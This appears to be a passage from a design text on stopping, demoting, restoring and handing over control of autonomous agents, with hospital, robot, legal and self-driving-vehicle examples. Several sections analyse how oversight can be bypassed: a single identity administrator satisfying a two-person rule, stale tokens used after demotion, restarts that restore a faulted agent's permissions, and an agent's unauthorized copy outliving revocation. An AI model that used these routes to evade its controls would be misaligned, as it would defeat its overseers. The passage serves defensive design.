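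It makes sense to let many people order a stop, since a needless stop usually does less harm than a mistaken promotion. Suppose twelve duty engineers can each suspend the hospital's agent, and each has a 20% chance of spotting a given fault in time. If they spot faults independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%, compared with 20% if only one person could suspend the agent. For promotions, extra people help when all of them have to agree. If one person wrongly approves an unready agent 10% of the time, two independent approvers both do so only 1% of the time. Both calculations are optimistic if everyone is looking at the same dashboard, because their errors are then less likely to be independent.

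Giving twelve engineers a stop button also leads to more needless stops. If each engineer makes one every two years, the hospital has six a year. Under its present table, a suspended agent returns to Advise and later needs 30 clean days in Act with approval before it can act alone. Six needless stops spread evenly over the year would therefore keep it out of Act alone for at least 180 days. The hospital could shorten this time without making the agent harder to stop by counting the clean days before a stop towards the 30, provided the incident review finds no fault and nothing in the agent has changed.

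Malicious stops are harder to handle. Requiring a second engineer to confirm each stop would block an intruder who has only one stolen login, but it would also delay genuine stops. It is better to let every stop take effect and revoke a login's right to order stops if someone abuses it. Someone other than the head of network security should decide when to revoke that right, since the head might be tempted to silence an engineer who keeps stopping a useful agent.

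Stopping is also not always the safe choice. A drone that cuts its motors in flight falls on whatever is below, so the people around it need to know about a problem even if nobody can stop the drone. Drone traffic management has states for this. Operators share their planned flights through service suppliers, companies whose software exchanges the plans to keep drones apart. The interface specification for ASTM F3548-21, a technical standard for these exchanges, defines four states for a flight plan before it ends:

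| State | Meaning | Proof that the supplier knows the nearby plans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | the supplier has shared the plan, but it is not yet in use | required |
| Activated | the plan is in use | required |
| Nonconforming | the drone is temporarily outside its planned airspace | not required |
| Contingent | the drone cannot get back to its plan, and the only next state is Ended | not required |

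The proof is a set of version numbers showing that the supplier has the latest plans of all relevant flights nearby. A supplier may leave it out when reporting trouble, because a drone already off course cannot first arrange a gap in the traffic. The Nonconforming state records that the drone has left its planned airspace, and other suppliers can then ask for its position. The state does not give the drone permission to leave.

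The supplier's software can carry out these transitions and inform the other suppliers, but a person is responsible for the flight. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small drones, the remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the operation and has final authority over it.

### Second signatures

A two-person rule requires two people to authorize a transition, so that a single mistake, bribe or stolen password is not enough to cause one. The Override Panel in *AgentCity* extends the idea to a committee of human adjudicators, which can freeze and unfreeze operations, amend the constitution and order sanctions. The recommended size is seven, and the quorum is at least five. Adjudicators with ties to a participating agent may not take part. Nobody may be the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same type.

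Each adjudicator puts down a deposit, which the panel can confiscate by a two-thirds vote. In the proposed settings, the deposits add up to the value of the mission under review, so a briber who needs five of seven adjudicators must compensate them for deposits worth about 71% of that value. *AgentCity* concludes that bribery would be economically irrational, but this assumes that the briber has nothing to gain beyond the mission. Someone who wants to get into a hospital's network may be willing to pay far more. Three corrupt adjudicators out of seven could also protect one another, because confiscation needs five votes and only four honest members remain.

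The panel needs the same minimum quorum to freeze work as to unfreeze it, so it could be slow to stop anything. The Guardian therefore freezes suspect work on its own and leaves the rest to the panel.

A second signature also adds little protection if the signer cannot judge what they are signing. In *AgentCity*, an adjudicator must approve the code that governs a high-risk mission. Adjudicators need a computer science degree and ten hours of training, but the paper estimates that a human reviewer would catch only 30–50% of the backdoors hidden in the code's logic. Two independent reviewers who each caught 40% would together miss 36%. The experiment designed to evaluate the system simulates its human adjudicators, so it cannot show how well a real panel would do.

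### Deputies and deadlines

Each additional required signature makes it more likely that a signer will be unavailable. If the head of network security and the clinical safety officer are each reachable 90% of the time, independently, both are reachable only 81% of the time. If each has a deputy who is just as reachable, again independently, someone can sign for each role 98% of the time. The two must have different deputies, because a shared deputy could sign for both.

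US nuclear power plants have had to plan for accidents that begin at night, when managers may be absent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses four emergency classes: notification of unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. These classes describe a plant's condition rather than an autonomous system's authority, but the way the rules assign roles also suits autonomous systems. NUREG-0654 (1980), guidance from the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, calls for an emergency coordinator to be on shift at all times, with the authority to start emergency actions immediately and alone. Each plant must set out a line of succession for the post and specify which duties the coordinator may not delegate, including the decision to notify outside authorities and recommend measures to protect the public.

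Under Appendix E to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, a plant must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after its operators have indications that a threshold has been crossed, and to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes after the declaration. Another rule requires it to notify the NRC immediately after that, and no later than one hour after the declaration. If a plant uses all the time available, state and local authorities are notified 30 minutes after the first indications and the NRC after 75.

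Appendix E also states that the first 15 minutes are not a grace period in which to repair the plant and avoid a declaration. Without this rule, a coordinator would be tempted to wait and see whether the reading dropped again, because declaring an emergency is embarrassing and expensive.

If nobody decides by the deadline, a request to expand the agent's authority should lapse, and a proposed restriction should take effect. If the head and the clinical safety officer have not agreed on the agent's return within, for example, 24 hours, the decision can pass to their deputies, but the agent remains suspended until two people have signed.

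Overload is harder to notice than absence because overloaded staff can keep approving requests without reading them. The night staff receive sixty requests an hour. If a proper check takes three minutes, one person can handle twenty an hour, and the backlog grows by forty. The hospital would need three reviewers or an agent that makes fewer requests. It could also limit the number of unanswered requests and make the agent wait when it reaches the limit. Staff would then see the queue and could make urgent changes by hand.

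### The smallest group that can make it happen

The parties named in a table may not be the only ones who can bring a transition about. The method that Wu and colleagues call authority decomposition finds the others. It has four steps:

1. Choose one action and define exactly what changes when it happens.
2. List every route to that change. Besides the normal procedure, this includes software updates, password recovery, emergency overrides, maintenance access and switching off a check.
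3. For each route, write down whose cooperation it needs. Parties under common control count as one, even if they have separate accounts or machines.
4. Cross out every group that contains a smaller group able to do the same thing.

In symbols, Req(w) is the set of parties that route w needs. A group X can make action a happen if it contains everyone needed for at least one route:

X can cause a ⇔ Req(w) ⊆ X for some feasible route w

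The groups left after the last step are the *minimal* ones. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a device that produces digital signatures. Normally, one party issues the command and a second party controls the device that checks it and signs, so both have to cooperate. An administrator, however, can sign alone by installing maintenance firmware and using the maintenance interface. The minimal groups are therefore {commander, device controller} and {administrator}.

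The same thing can happen to the hospital. Its agent may leave Suspended only after the head of network security (H) and the clinical safety officer (S) have both signed with their own logins. An identity administrator (A) looks after everyone's accounts and helps people who have lost their phones. The administrator can reset the head's password and link the account to a new phone, do the same to the safety officer's account, and then sign as each of them. There are now two routes:

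- normal procedure: Req = {H, S}
- credential recovery: Req = {A}

One person can now satisfy the two-person rule. The guard still works as designed, because it receives two valid signatures from the right accounts, but the log lists two people who knew nothing about the transition. Wu and colleagues find the same problem in a payment system that requires two approvers out of three. If the approvers' credentials share one recovery system, whoever controls that system can supply both approvals.

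The hospital could give the two accounts to separate administrators, A₁ for the head's and A₂ for the safety officer's. The minimal groups are then {H, S}, {H, A₂}, {A₁, S} and {A₁, A₂}, so the transition again needs two people. If the hospital has only one administrator, it can require the safety officer's consent to reset the head's login and the head's consent to reset the safety officer's. The minimal groups become {H, S}, {A, H} and {A, S}. The administrator alone cannot reset either login, because each reset requires consent given through the other login, which the administrator doesn't yet control.

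There may be other routes. An engineer who can edit the transition table could delete the requirement for two signatures. Someone who can restore backups could bring back the permissions from before the suspension, and the supplier might be able to restart the agent through an update. Any of these would add another one-person group. Wu and colleagues test whether a check is independent of someone by asking whether that person can change its rule, supply everything it accepts, disable it or bypass it. The identity administrator can supply everything the check accepts, and the engineer can change its rule.

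Wu and colleagues also apply the method to a signing system designed by their own company, Havenlon. Normally, five parties must contribute, including a user and an online service that each sign the request. The computer that issues commands can also replace the certificates the system uses to check those two signatures. If it installs its own certificates, it can supply both signatures, which reduces the number of parties needed from five to three, though it still cannot complete the signing alone. Wu and colleagues assume that different people control the five parties, which the design documents do not establish, and they leave open whether a deployed device has other ways to reduce the number.

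The method depends on a complete list of routes, since an administrator left off the list appears in none of the groups. The published examples are worked cases and don't test whether analysts find the hidden routes in a running system. The method also gives no probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish a trusted administrator from a careless one. But it takes little effort to try on a table with a few rows, and it works for restrictions too. For a suspension, the hospital wants many groups of one, and it should also look for anyone who could block the stop, for instance by switching off the monitor.

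### The hospital's responsible parties

The hospital can now fill in the missing column. The table includes the new direct move from Act with approval to Advise.

| Transition | Who may make the move | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Advise → Act with approval | head of network security | the head |
| Act with approval → Act alone | head of network security | the head |
| Act alone → Act with approval | software, under the head's standing rule | the head |
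| Act with approval → Advise | the head, or software under the head's standing rule | the head |
| any other state → Suspended | any duty engineer, or the monitor under the head's standing rule | the engineer for an order, the head for the rule |
| Suspended → Advise | the head and the clinical safety officer jointly | both |

An engineer who orders a suspension should have to explain it but should not face punishment if the alarm was false. Otherwise engineers will hesitate, and the hospital will lose most of the benefit of having twelve of them.

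The head can expand the agent's authority without anyone else's approval. This is a weak point because the head's department saves work when the agent does more. The guards limit this risk by requiring an accepted test report or a clean month before each promotion. The hospital also tells the clinical safety officer about every promotion, so someone outside the department can object.

The hospital keeps the agent in Suspended until both the head and the clinical safety officer sign for its return. It requires both signatures because the head can judge whether the network fault is fixed, and the clinical safety officer can judge whether the wards could cope if it happened again.

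## What a transition changes in operation

Suppose a duty engineer suspends the hospital's agent. The software writes "Suspended" in the agent's record and the dashboard turns red. If nothing else happens, the agent can go on changing network rules, because the firewalls check its login, which still works, rather than its status. A status label affects the agent only if some component reads it before each action and blocks any action the status doesn't allow, or if the same transition also takes away the agent's means of acting.

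The operational effect in each row therefore has to cover eight things:

| Effect | What the row must settle | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | which requests other systems accept from now on | only the label changes |
| Credentials | which logins, keys and tokens stop working, and when | the agent carries on with an old key |
| Running tasks | whether to finish, undo or freeze them | a change stays half made |
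| Sub-agents | whether agents that this one started lose their authority too | a helper continues the work |
| Queued work | whether to cancel it, hold it or check it again | an old request runs after the suspension |
| Physical motion | how a machine comes to rest | a robot drops what it is holding |
| Notifications | who must know, and how soon | a ward waits for an agent that is off |
| Return state | where the agent goes if it comes back | a "resume" button restores full authority |

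### Credentials and the four-state model

An agent's permissions are rules in the systems it acts on, and its credentials prove its identity to those systems. Removing a permission stops the agent at one system, whichever credential it uses, while revoking a credential stops it at every system that checks whether the credential is still valid.

Some credentials are much harder to revoke than others. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, compares the main types. A static API key is a fixed string that works for anyone who holds it until someone replaces it by hand. A workload identity, which proves which program is calling, is short-lived and easy to replace. If the hospital's agent uses a five-minute token and the service that issues tokens refuses to renew it, the agent loses access within five minutes,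 even if the revocation message never reaches a firewall.

Killing an agent's process does not necessarily remove its authority. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture for running agents across many machines, in which an agent's identity is separate from its running copy, so the agent can restart without losing its authority. This is useful after a crash, but if the agent was stopped because of a fault, a program that restarts crashed software could bring it back with all its permissions.

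Surapani and colleagues give an agent's identity four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. The list includes neither "revoked" nor "deleted", and the difference between the four words is worth keeping:

- Suspension stops the agent for now. Its record and its owner stay in place, and a named party may let it return.
- Revocation withdraws a particular grant or credential. An agent may lose its key to the firewall and keep its access to the logs. Revocation can also be routine, for example when a task ends.
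- Retirement is final. The agent never becomes active again, but its record remains.
- Deletion erases the record. An investigator may then be unable to establish which agent made a change or who owned it.

Designs use these words inconsistently. In Ericsson's trust scheme for network tools, for example, a Revoked tool may return to Restricted, so revocation there is closer to suspension. A row that specifies the credentials and the return state avoids the confusion.

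### Authority at issue and at execution

A credential reflects its issuer's decision at the time of issue. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft from an industry standards group, concerns what can change between that decision and the action. Suppose the agent receives a one-hour token at 9:00 while it is in Act alone, and the hospital demotes it at 9:10. At 9:20 the agent uses the token to make a change without approval. The token is genuine, belongs to the right agent and hasn't expired, so a firewall that checks only those things accepts the change. This is another case of stale authorization, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

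The draft calls a related failure "ghost execution", in which an agent keeps acting after the purpose of its task has ended. If the hospital lets the agent open a connection for a contractor's test, the permission should end with the test. Automatically renewing the token overnight extends only the credential, and nobody has decided to extend the task.

The condition of the person who granted the authority may also have changed. The draft proposes checking whether that person can still redirect or revoke the agent, using five states that range from normal to permanently incapacitated. If someone whose agent pays their bills becomes confused, the agent would keep to what they authorized beforehand and not treat new instructions as authoritative. If they stop responding altogether, authority would pass to a person they had designated. The draft leaves open who determines which state someone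 is in. A hospital can rely on deputies instead.

The general remedy is to check authority again when the agent acts. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* does this with a version number called an authority epoch, which goes up by one whenever the agent's effective authority changes. Each approval carries the epoch in which it was issued, and the enforcement software rejects it if that epoch is no longer current. If the hospital suspends its agent while fourteen approved changes are waiting under epoch 7, the epoch becomes 8 and all fourteen approvals stop working without anyone having to find them. Permits in *Faramesh* may also carry a time window, and an action delayed beyond it needs a new evaluation.

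Even then, a revocation and an action can happen at almost the same moment. Bucci and Lu call this race unavoidable in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a companion draft from the same foundation. They want the rules to specify whether an action already in progress may finish and how to record the outcome.

Delaying an action before it executes allows time for a revocation to take effect. In an example in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an agent submits a $50,000 trade to a blockchain, where it must wait for 64 blocks. The owner revokes the agent's trading rights 5 blocks after the submission. The network needs about 20 blocks to make the revocation final, so it takes effect at block 25 and the trade fails. A revocation at block 50 would become final only around block 70, too late to be sure of stopping the trade. The delay must therefore cover both the time people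 need to notice the problem and the time the network needs to make the revocation final. The hospital could hold risky rule changes for a minute in this way, but not a change that a ward needs immediately.

Sometimes the check is impossible because the service that holds the current state is down. Both foundation drafts make refusal the default, and the threat model allows explicit exceptions, such as emergency access. The hospital's firewalls should refuse new changes from the agent but keep enforcing the existing rules, because blocking all traffic would cut off the patient monitors.

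### Tasks and sub-agents already at work

Revoking authority does not undo work that an agent has already started. Sharma and Shah set out a sequence for revocation while an agent's delegated work is in progress:

1. The control software invalidates the grant and every grant derived from it, and notifies the systems where agents are running.
2. Those systems start no new work. They cancel or contain actions in progress according to the kind of side effect, and report any sub-agents they can't reach.
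3. External services revoke their credentials where they support this.
4. The log records when the revocation happened, how long it took to spread, which actions finished first and what exposure remains.
5. If it took longer to spread than the declared limit, people handle it as an incident.

An unreachable sub-agent is the hardest case. Sharma and Shah propose giving each grant an expiry time, with short-lived grants and live checks for high-risk work, so that a disconnected sub-agent eventually loses its authority. They present no test results for their sequence. They also leave the classification of side effects to a later specification, so an organization that adopts the sequence must decide for itself which actions to cancel and which to contain.

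An action may also have an unknown result. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) discusses a request that times out. If the agent asked a firewall to open a port and received no reply, the port may be open or closed, so someone has to inspect the firewall before retrying or undoing the request. Even then, closing the port does not recover patient records that somebody copied while it was open.

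An agent may be replaced before it has fulfilled its commitments. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) includes a test case in which an agent has lost its grant and its successor arrives without one. The system must refuse the successor's actions until the successor receives fresh authority, while keeping the first agent's outstanding commitment visible. For example, if the hospital's agent had scheduled a ward's connection to reopen at six, somebody still has to reopen it.

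### Withdrawing authority and stopping a robot

The safest way to withdraw a robot's authority may be to let it keep moving for a while. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a governance proposal for robots, argues that withdrawing authority and physically stopping are different acts. Its main example is a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. If a monitor detects a problem halfway through, simply stopping the robot may injure the patient.

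They propose a graduated sequence:

1. The robot loses its full authorization and continues in a fallback mode with narrower limits.
2. It slows down and keeps only the autonomy it needs to reach a safe point.
3. It reaches that point, for example by returning the patient to a supported position.
4. It asks a qualified operator to take over and reports its condition and what triggered the request.
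5. If nobody takes over in time, it makes a controlled stop.
6. A breach of a hard safety limit may require an emergency stop at any stage.

The sequence draws on three stop categories in IEC 60204-1, an electrical safety standard for machinery. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Categories 1 and 2 both bring the machine to a controlled stop, but Category 1 then cuts the power, while Category 2 leaves it on. A robot that needs its motors to support a patient may be safer with Category 2.

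The transition table therefore cannot move the robot straight from full authority to none. The fallback mode is a separate authority state with just enough permission to put the patient down. If the software revoked every credential in the first step, the robot might be unable to complete the third step.

Some situations do call for an immediate stop. Eide and Holt's hard limits cover collisions, excessive force and a sudden exit from the permitted operating conditions, such as a door opening into an area that nobody has cleared. If the robot's arm is pressing on the patient's chest, taking time to reach a planned resting position could worsen the injury. But the robot may also be bearing the patient's weight, and cutting its power could cause a fall unless its brakes hold. Eide and Holt write that a breach of a hard limit "may require" a Category 0 stop, which leaves this case to whoever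 writes the rules for each robot. One reasonable rule would be to cut the power if the robot is carrying nothing, and otherwise to stop the motion at once but keep the power on.

Software can need an immediate stop too. An agent that is sending patient records to an outside server has no safe point to reach, and the leak gets worse every second. The hospital should cut the connection first and deal with the interrupted task afterwards. But if an agent is halfway through moving a database, stopping it abruptly may do more damage than letting it work for another minute.

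These cases limit the use of the graduated sequence, but they support the distinction behind it. If an emergency stop leaves the robot's authorization in place, the robot can start again as soon as someone releases the button. The row should include both stopping the robot and withdrawing its authorization, even when they happen together.

Eide and Holt have not tested the sequence and give no time limits for its steps. They also do not say whether the mechanism that withdraws authority needs a certified reliability rating of its own. In their scheme, a robot regains its authorization in stages. A person first confirms each consequential action, then the robot works under full supervision for a trial period, and an audit must be complete before authorization is restored. They reserve revocation for faults that need retraining or hardware repair, and a revoked robot must pass its entire certification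 again.

### Legal revocation and actual cessation

An agent that deals with outsiders can lose its legal authority before it stops acting. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which registers each agent to a legal person and turns parts of contracts into rules that software can enforce. AULA logs the end of an agent's legal authority and the end of its technical operation as separate, timestamped events, so that people can measure the interval between them. If a hospital revokes its purchasing agent's authority at 10:00 and the agent places its last order at 10:04, the interval is four minutes.

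The hospital may still have to pay for that order. Blycha and colleagues point out that, at common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorized remains bound to an outsider who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. The transition's legal effect therefore depends partly on notification. AULA sends the revocation to the other parties' software, which then refuses the agent's credential and any sub-agent credentials derived from it. A party that doesn't receive the message can rely on the credential only until it expires.

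A copy that an agent made outside the rules can keep running after revocation because it has no derived credential to revoke. Parties using AULA will refuse to deal with the copy, but it can still deal with others. A contract may also delay revocation by requiring a notice or remedy period. The delay may be sensible for a disputed invoice but would be dangerous for an agent under an attacker's control, so such a contract should let the hospital suspend the agent or narrow its scope immediately. AULA has no empirical validation yet. Legislation would determine whether an entry in its registry counts as notice to people outside the contract.

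### How many actions happen before the stop

The number of actions an agent takes between a fault and the moment it loses its authority is easy to estimate:

exposure = actions per second × (detection + decision + propagation)

Suppose an agent takes five actions a second. A monitor needs 30 seconds to detect the fault, a person needs 120 seconds to decide, and the order takes 20 seconds to reach every system:

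5 × (30 + 120 + 20) = 850 actions

This total excludes tasks still running. If forty of them each have three steps left and the row allows them to finish, the total rises to 970.

| Delay | Seconds | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 | 150 |
| Decision | 120 | 600 |
| Propagation | 20 | 100 |

The decision delay is the one to cut first, because halving it reduces the exposure by 300 actions, while removing the other two delays would reduce it by only 250. A standing rule that suspends the agent as soon as the monitor detects a fault would reduce the exposure to 250 actions, but it would also suspend the agent on every false alarm.

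Slowing the agent down while a person decides works almost as well. Suppose the alarm automatically limits the agent to one action every ten seconds, and this order also takes 20 seconds to arrive. The agent takes 150 actions before the alarm and 100 more before the limit applies. It takes another 12 in the remaining 120 seconds before a suspension can take effect, for a total of 262. If the alarm is false, the hospital has a slow agent for about two minutes instead of a suspended one.

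If the systems check only whether a credential has expired, shortening the credential's life becomes the top priority. With a 15-minute credential, the agent could continue for up to 900 seconds after the decision, and the exposure could reach 5 × 1,050 = 5,250 actions. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) suggests limiting credentials by the number of operations, because a time limit allows more damage the faster an agent works. A credential good for 50 actions permits at most 50 more once the issuer stops renewing it, whatever the agent's speed. This limit doesn't reduce the 750 actions before the decision, because the issuer is still renewing the credential then.

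The hospital's agent makes at most about one change a minute, so it could make only about three in the same 170 seconds. Saving a minute on the decision matters much less here than properly handling a change that the suspension interrupts.

### The hospital's operational effects

A single network change often takes several commands. To connect a ward's monitors to a new server, the agent may remove the old path and then open a new one. If a suspension takes effect between the two commands, the monitors can't reach either server, and the agent no longer has permission to fix this.

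The hospital therefore gives the job to a separate program, the network controller, which has its own credential and saves the existing rules before each change. After a suspension, the controller normally restores the saved rules. But if the agent was closing a path that an intruder was using, restoring them would reopen it. So the head of network security signs a list that specifies, for each type of change, whether the controller should restore the old rules or complete the new ones. The agent cannot edit the list, because a compromised agent could otherwise make the controller complete a harmful change. A duty engineer can overrule the list in a particular case, and the hospital should rehearse the procedure to find out how long it takes.

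| Transition | Permissions and credentials | Unfinished and queued changes |
|---|---|---|
| Advise → Act with approval | issue a credential that works only with a person's approval attached | earlier recommendations remain recommendations; the agent must submit them again |
| Act with approval → Act alone | issue a short-lived credential that needs no approval | people still decide the requests already waiting, and refusals stand |
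| Act alone → Act with approval | revoke the current credential and issue one that requires approval | the controller follows the signed list for half-applied changes; queued changes wait for approval |
| Act with approval → Advise | revoke permission to make changes; keep read access | a duty engineer finishes or reverses half-applied changes; waiting requests become recommendations |
| any other state → Suspended | revoke all credentials of the agent and its helpers | the controller follows the signed list; the software cancels the queue |
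| Suspended → Advise | issue a new read-only credential; old ones stay revoked | nothing resumes, and the agent starts with an empty queue |

As the second row shows, requests already waiting for review stay with the reviewers, because a promotion could otherwise put through a change that a reviewer was about to refuse. After each transition, the software notifies everyone on the hospital's existing list. A suspension notice also names the engineer who will make urgent changes by hand. The table omits physical motion because the agent moves no machinery.

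In a suspension, the software first revokes the agent's credentials so that the agent cannot add to the queue while the software is clearing it. The controller then deals with half-applied changes. Until every firewall has confirmed the revocation, the dashboard should show "Suspending" and list the firewalls that have not confirmed it, so that an engineer can disconnect the agent from them by hand.

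## Handing control between machine and human

A handover is a transition in which control passes between a machine and a human, or between two controllers. One side can carry out a demotion alone, but a handover takes time and needs a second party who is ready. Suppose the hospital's agent is acting alone and has to move a ward's connection in the next twenty minutes. It finds a type of firewall that its tests never covered, so a duty engineer has to take over the job. The handover has six steps:

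| Step | What happens | Who holds control |
|---|---|---|
| Request | the software pages the duty engineer | agent |
| Notice of the situation | the page gives the reason, the unfinished work and the time left | agent |
| Acknowledgement | the engineer confirms having read the page and being able to take over | agent |
| Transfer | the permission software blocks the agent's login for this job and opens the engineer's | passes to the engineer |
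| Confirmation | the engineer and the dashboard both receive notice of the change | engineer |
| Fallback, if nobody acknowledges in time | the network controller restores the saved rules and bars further changes | network controller |

The agent keeps control until the engineer acknowledges the request. If it lost control as soon as the page went out, nobody would be managing the connection until the engineer was ready to take over. This order only suits an agent that still works properly. If the agent is faulty, the hospital should first switch to the fallback, the network controller, and the engineer then takes over from it.

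The confirmation can also get lost, leaving the engineer in control without knowing it. Adding more messages, such as an acknowledgment of the confirmation, never removes this uncertainty completely, because those messages could get lost too. The hospital can limit the harm by having the firewalls accept changes from only one login at a time. Two controllers then cannot make conflicting changes, and the engineer can find out who is in control by checking which login the firewalls accept.

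### Switching on automated lane keeping

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) makes most of these steps a condition of approval for vehicles with an automated lane keeping system, which steers, brakes and accelerates within its lane for long periods without driver input. The original regulation limited the system to 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the system must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

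Switching the system on is a handover from human to machine. The driver has to take a deliberate action, and seven conditions must hold:

- The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened.
- The driver is available to take control back.
- No failure affects the system's safe operation.
- The device that records the system's activity is working.
- The weather and the road allow the system to operate.
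- The system has passed its self-check.
- The road bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

In a transition table, the driver's action is the trigger and the seven conditions form the guard. If the guard blocks activation, the vehicle must show this to the driver. W3C's rules would silently discard the request, which could leave the driver with hands off the wheel while the machine is not in control.

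The conditions continue to matter after activation. If one stops holding, the system must normally start handing control back at once.

The driver's availability is the hardest condition to check. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, have each shown availability within the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must start a handover.

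### Calling the driver back

The regulation calls the request a transition demand. For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the vehicle to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. It must also issue one immediately if a failure prevents it from meeting the regulation.

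The system keeps driving while it waits:

1. At 0 seconds, it gives a visual warning together with a sound or vibration, and shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel. The vehicle's own screens stop showing anything the driver was using for other activities.
2. By 4 seconds at the latest, it makes the warning stronger and includes vibration, unless the vehicle is stationary.
3. At 10 seconds at the earliest, if the driver still hasn't taken over, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stop.

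After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre immediately. Ten seconds is otherwise a minimum, so a manufacturer may give drivers longer.

A vehicle covers 16.7 metres a second at 60 km/h and 36.1 at 130 km/h. During the manoeuvre, the system should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s² in ordinary cases. The stopping distance at that rate is v²/(2 × 4), where v is the speed in metres per second.

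| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the first 4 seconds | 67 m | 144 m |
| Distance in 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Ten seconds plus stopping | about 200 m | about 525 m |

A vehicle that holds 130 km/h until the manoeuvre begins must therefore start its demand at least 525 metres before the driver's exit.

Ten seconds is too long to wait for a driver to respond to an unexpected obstacle. A system approved for 130 km/h must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the vehicle covers in 4.2 seconds. A driver watching a film would reach a stationary lorry just after the warning grew stronger, so the system has to deal with the lorry itself. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², the rate the regulation uses for its detection ranges, the vehicle stops in 130 metres. The ten-second wait is safe only because the system must be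 able to drive, brake and avoid foreseeable collisions until the driver takes over.

### Taking over, or failing to

A driver can switch the system off with the same control that activated it, which needs protection against accidental use, such as requiring a double press. Steering firmly enough also switches it off, and so does braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. During a transition demand, the driver can switch it off just by taking hold of the wheel, provided the system confirms that they are attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road.

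A driver can override the system without switching it off. If the driver brakes harder than the system without holding the wheel, the vehicle follows the driver's braking, but the system goes on steering and issues a transition demand. The driver might wrongly assume that braking had switched everything off, as it does with many cruise controls. To prevent this, the "on" signal must stay lit until the system is off, and switching it off must normally produce a sound unless the transition demand has already produced one.

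According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules contain exceptions. The system may weaken or suppress an input that would create an imminent risk of collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay switching off until that risk has passed. These exceptions protect a driver who wakes up and grabs the wheel, but they also mean that the system may briefly block a correct command if its assessment of the danger is wrong.

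After the system switches off, the vehicle must not automatically enter another mode that continuously steers or controls speed. Emergency braking and similar protections stay on.

If the driver doesn't take over, the minimum risk manoeuvre brings the vehicle to a stop with its hazard lights on. The vehicle may stop on the hard shoulder if the system is capable of changing lanes and can do so safely. Otherwise, it stops in its own lane. The driver can still take control during the manoeuvre. Once the vehicle has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver cannot reactivate it until the next engine start.

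A driver who falls asleep could therefore travel a long way before the transition demand ends. The signs of availability may take 30 seconds to lapse, the warning may last 15 seconds, and the transition demand lasts at least 10. At 130 km/h, the vehicle covers about two kilometres in these 55 seconds. This is safer than it sounds because the system is in control throughout, but only if the system is working.

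The regulation specifies who controls the vehicle at each moment, but it doesn't determine who is responsible for a crash. It sets requirements for approving vehicles and leaves drivers' duties to other rules. The vehicle must record each transition demand and its reason, and each time the system switches on or off, with times accurate to one second, so an investigator can at least establish the sequence of events.

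### Vehicles with no one to take over

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations of their kind. They cover cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

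Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles* explains that in the UN framework, an "ADS user" is any human occupant, driver, fallback user or passenger of an automated driving system. Only the fallback user is there to take over when the system requests it. The rules divide automated driving features into ADSF-1, which can hand control to a fallback user, and ADSF-2. According to a proposal from the engineering association SAE, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an ADSF-2 feature has no fallback response that needs a fallback user. ADSF-2 therefore has no sequence of request, acknowledgement and transfer, and its fallback cannot depend on a person even when people are in the vehicle.

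One question is whether a vehicle without a fallback user needs to stop more safely than a vehicle with one. Draft guidance had suggested that ADSF-2 could meet a lower standard, which SAE considered a mistake. SAE proposed that both types aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules when they leave the conditions they are designed for. This makes sense because a fallback user who has fallen asleep cannot take over.

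Other details remain open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that in April 2026 experts recommended leaving out one explanation of how the two types fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", because the drafting group had not fully explored the differences. A British proposal for the guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), considers what happens when a police officer or other road safety agent orders a vehicle to move. An ADSF-1 vehicle may hand over to its fallback user. Manufacturers may also provide for remote intervention or let the officer drive. An officer who drives would become the new controller without having been in the vehicle or on any list of its users, and would have the greatest need for notice of the situation.

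Regulation No. 157 contains many fixed numbers, whereas the new rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles on the road, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A manufacturer can use it to justify a different handover time for a slow shuttle than for a lorry on a motorway, but outsiders will find it harder to check than a ten-second rule.

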